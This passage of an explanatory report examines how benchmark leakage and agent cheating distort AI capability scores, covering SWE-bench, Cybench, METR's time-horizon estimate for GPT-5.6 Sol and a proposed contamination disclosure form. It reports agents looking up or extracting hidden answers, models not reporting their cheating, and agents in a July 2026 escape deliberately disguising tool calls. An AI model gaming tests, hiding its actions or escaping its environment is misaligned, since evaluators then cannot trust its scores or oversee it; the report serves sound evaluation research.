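Jain reports SWE-bench Multilingual scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 at the highest effort setting. Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher with open access but only 6.0 points higher in the stricter harness, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. Some of that lost improvement may have been real, because the stricter harness also blocked online documentation, which Opus 4.8 may be better at using.

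NIST notes that o3 and GPT-5, the only models that solved Cybench challenges using online write-ups, were among the newer and more capable agents in its review. CAISI warns that the problem may grow if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat. However, Cursor saw no such increase between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Copies of a benchmark accumulate on the web, so the same agent might find more answers this year than last year. Comparing a new result with an old published score mixes this effect with any improvement in the agent. If the older agent is still offered by its developer, rerunning it in the same restricted harness as the new one avoids the problem.

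Constant leakage distorts a trend in the opposite direction, making progress look slower than it is. If every agent finds 25% of the answers, an improvement from 56% to 60% appears as one from 67% to 70%.

### Safety thresholds

Some developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of a dangerous ability. A contaminated test can trigger those safeguards too early. If a hacking challenge counts as solved after one success in several attempts, GPT-5's three looked-up solutions on Cybench's 40 challenges could add up to 7.5 percentage points to its score, even though such cases made up only 0.3% of all Cybench logs.

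Removing tools to prevent leaks can lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability, because a real attacker can use the web. CAISI notes that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's ability, and that overly strict rules can hide what a model could do in practice. Its prompt for CVE-Bench used to forbid agents from looking up more details about a vulnerability, although human researchers often download the target's source code and inspect it. The new prompt allows agents to inspect source code but still bans published analyses and exploit code. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, while its security tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

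Since leaks mostly raise scores and restrictions mostly lower them, the two kinds of test are informative in opposite cases.

| Test condition | Score above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Open access, with possible leaks | Inconclusive, since leaks may explain it | Fairly strong evidence that the ability is below the threshold |
| Restricted access, without leaks | Fairly strong evidence that the ability is above the threshold | Inconclusive, since the model may have lacked useful tools |

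If both tests lead to the same verdict, an evaluator can stop worrying about leaks, provided the model made a real effort and had enough attempts. Jain warns that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour in ways that blocking the web would not prevent. In that case, even a metadata leak could matter.

The threat being assessed also affects whether a leaked solution exaggerates the danger. A contest flag is useless outside the contest, but a real attacker can use published exploit code too. Finding that code is therefore part of the dangerous ability if the threshold concerns attacks on unpatched systems with known flaws, but it inflates the result if the threshold concerns discovering new flaws.

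METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had great difficulty measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
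|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. That is a leak, but METR also counted other exploits and gives no separate figure for leaks. How cheating is treated also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put the model far ahead of Opus 4.6.

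METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach seems reasonable when a test fails, but the conclusion then depends on the other evidence. OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

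### Whether finding an answer should count

Many users would be glad if an agent found an existing fix instead of spending an hour writing a new one, so some evaluators would count the lookup as a success. Jain, whose own harness blocks such lookups, accepts that broad access may be part of the task when a test measures how well agents use the environment around a real codebase.

*CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark of hacking challenges, takes a middle position. The study gave an agent a web search tool and had it begin each challenge with a search, because human competitors work this way. It still defines reliance on an earlier write-up as cheating, since a write-up usually explains the key steps. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* scores more strictly, giving zero credit to any attempt in which the agent found the solution on the internet.

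The main objection to counting lookups as successes is that the score then supports a claim about retrieval, not about solving new problems. In a task called discover_sorting, described by Shao and colleagues, an agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task description pointed to a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that published design and got full marks, with no sign in the record that it had searched for a design of its own. Shao and colleagues stress that such behaviour can comply with every rule and still invalidate the measurement, which in this case was supposed to show that the agent could discover a design.

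The two sides disagree less about agents than about the work that the score should predict. If a company's bugs mostly have public fixes, an open-access score is the more relevant one. If its code is private, there is no fix to find. For a company where 10% of bugs have public fixes, Cursor's two SWE-Bench Pro scores for Opus 4.8 Max, with open and restricted access, give a rough estimate of the success rate:

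0.10 × 87.1% + 0.90 × 73.0% = 74.4%

This assumes that the company's bugs are otherwise similar to the benchmark's and that the stricter harness removed only leaks.

Leaked benchmark questions are a poor test of retrieval because they may be online word for word with their answers next to them, which is true of few real questions. A test designed for searching, such as BrowseComp-Plus, measures retrieval better, and evaluators can report its result separately.

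### A disclosure form for each score

Most of these judgments require information beyond the score itself. Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a four-field form with each score, rather than one form for the whole benchmark, because acquired contamination can differ from run to run.

The first field gives the results for each subgroup of items (stratum), with the number of items and a confidence interval. The second gives the elicitation budget, meaning how hard the evaluators tried to get a good result. It includes the harness and its version, the limits on the agent, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators combined them. The third lists controls on the five types of contamination, and the fourth records whether others can generate fresh items in the same way.

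Each contamination type gets one of four entries: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. Evaluators should give a reason for an "unknown". The contamination status may be impossible to verify, they may not have checked it, or they may know it but be unable to disclose it. Angulo and colleagues allow "unknown" because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data, and requiring certainty would penalize candid evaluators.

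In a hypothetical evaluation, a research group tests a coding agent on 200 bugs from public projects, all fixed after the model's supposed training cutoff. The agent solves 122 of them, or 61%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subgroups | By programming language, as published with the benchmark. Python: 79 of 120 tasks, 66% (57–74%). Java: 43 of 80 tasks, 54% (43–65%) |
| Elicitation budget | Public harness, version 1.4; up to 100 turns per task; one attempt, with no selection among answers |
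| Direct contamination | Unknown, unverifiable: the tasks are newer than the stated training cutoff, but only the developer can confirm that date |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: some of the bug discussions are older than the cutoff |
| Temporal contamination | Unknown, unverifiable: the repairs are newer than the stated cutoff, which nobody outside can confirm |
| Distributional contamination | Unknown, not assessed: the group tested no altered versions of the tasks |
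| Acquired contamination | Unknown, not assessed: the agent had no network access or project history, and people reviewed the transcripts, but nobody monitored whether it broke out of its container |
| Regeneration | The program that collects and filters the bugs is public |

The entry for acquired contamination may look too harsh. The form counts this type as controlled only if every applicable route is controlled, and escape from the test environment counts as controlled only if someone monitored the boundary. Angulo and colleagues' own example breaks this rule by marking acquired contamination as controlled without boundary monitoring, and they point out that the entry should be "unknown". For an ordinary coding test, readers will probably care more about the closed network and reviewed transcripts described in the note than about the overall status.

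From this form, a reader can conclude that the agent probably did not look up the fixes during the run. The form gives much weaker support for the claim that the agent would solve 61% of bugs in unfamiliar private code, because the training data are unknown and nobody tested the agent on altered tasks.

### What published reports disclose

Angulo and colleagues also checked how much of this information evaluators already publish. They audited 38 documents: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party reports. In each, they looked only at the first capability score in the text.

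| Information | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup results | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% |

No document addressed all five types of contamination. Of the 21 documents where the system could reach anything outside its weights, only one (5%) addressed acquired contamination. The standard was also lenient, since a clear statement about any one of network access, cleaning the environment, transcript review or boundary monitoring was enough.

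That 5% is also uncertain, because the two coders often disagreed about this type. Depending on how their disagreements are settled, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 45%. The one qualifying document came from the pilot phase, and without it the rate is zero. The coders looked only at each document's first score, so they may also have missed controls described for a later one. System cards did worst, with none of the 12 fully reporting any of the eight items, but they often cover dozens of evaluations and have little space for each.

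Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their form records what evaluators claim and cannot detect contamination. Their checking program flags weak entries, such as "controlled" without evidence, but cannot detect false ones. They also worry that filling in the form could become a ritual, with people writing "controlled" five times. Nobody has yet studied whether evaluators fill it in correctly or whether it helps readers understand scores better.

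Even honest evaluators may not know what an agent did. AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. In the July 2026 escape that Angulo and colleagues describe, investigators estimated that agents had deliberately disguised tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts.

Publishing the evidence for a score helps more than assuring readers that the score is valid. Terminal-Bench now requires full trajectories for every passing attempt on its leaderboard. CAISI suggests that evaluators who need to keep a test private could publish transcripts for a representative part of it. Ganhotra argues for a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and would apply it to companies' internal benchmarks too. The audit trail would include leakage checks, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset.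 OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but did not disclose what the benchmark contains or how it checked the tasks.

### Questions for a reader who has only a score

1. What is the score supposed to show? A level, a ranking, a trend and a safety verdict can each survive a different amount of inflation.
2. Were the answers public? For past bugs, old exams and finished competitions, assume that they were unless the evaluators explain otherwise.
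3. What could the agent reach during the test? If the report does not describe network access, files and project history, treat run-time contamination as unknown.
4. Did anyone review the transcripts, and how did they count the leaks they found? The inflation from those leaks cannot exceed the share of items that leaked and that the agent got right.
5. Is that maximum large enough to change the conclusion? The 11 BrowseComp answers that Anthropic flagged could have added at most 0.9 points, too little to explain the agent team's 2.8-point lead over a single agent.
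6. Did the systems in a ranking or trend have the same access, at about the same time? If not, part of the difference may come from the test conditions.
7. Is there a second score from a restricted run, a private test set or newly written tasks? If there is none, and the report answers few of the other questions, the score shows only how this system did on this test in this set-up.
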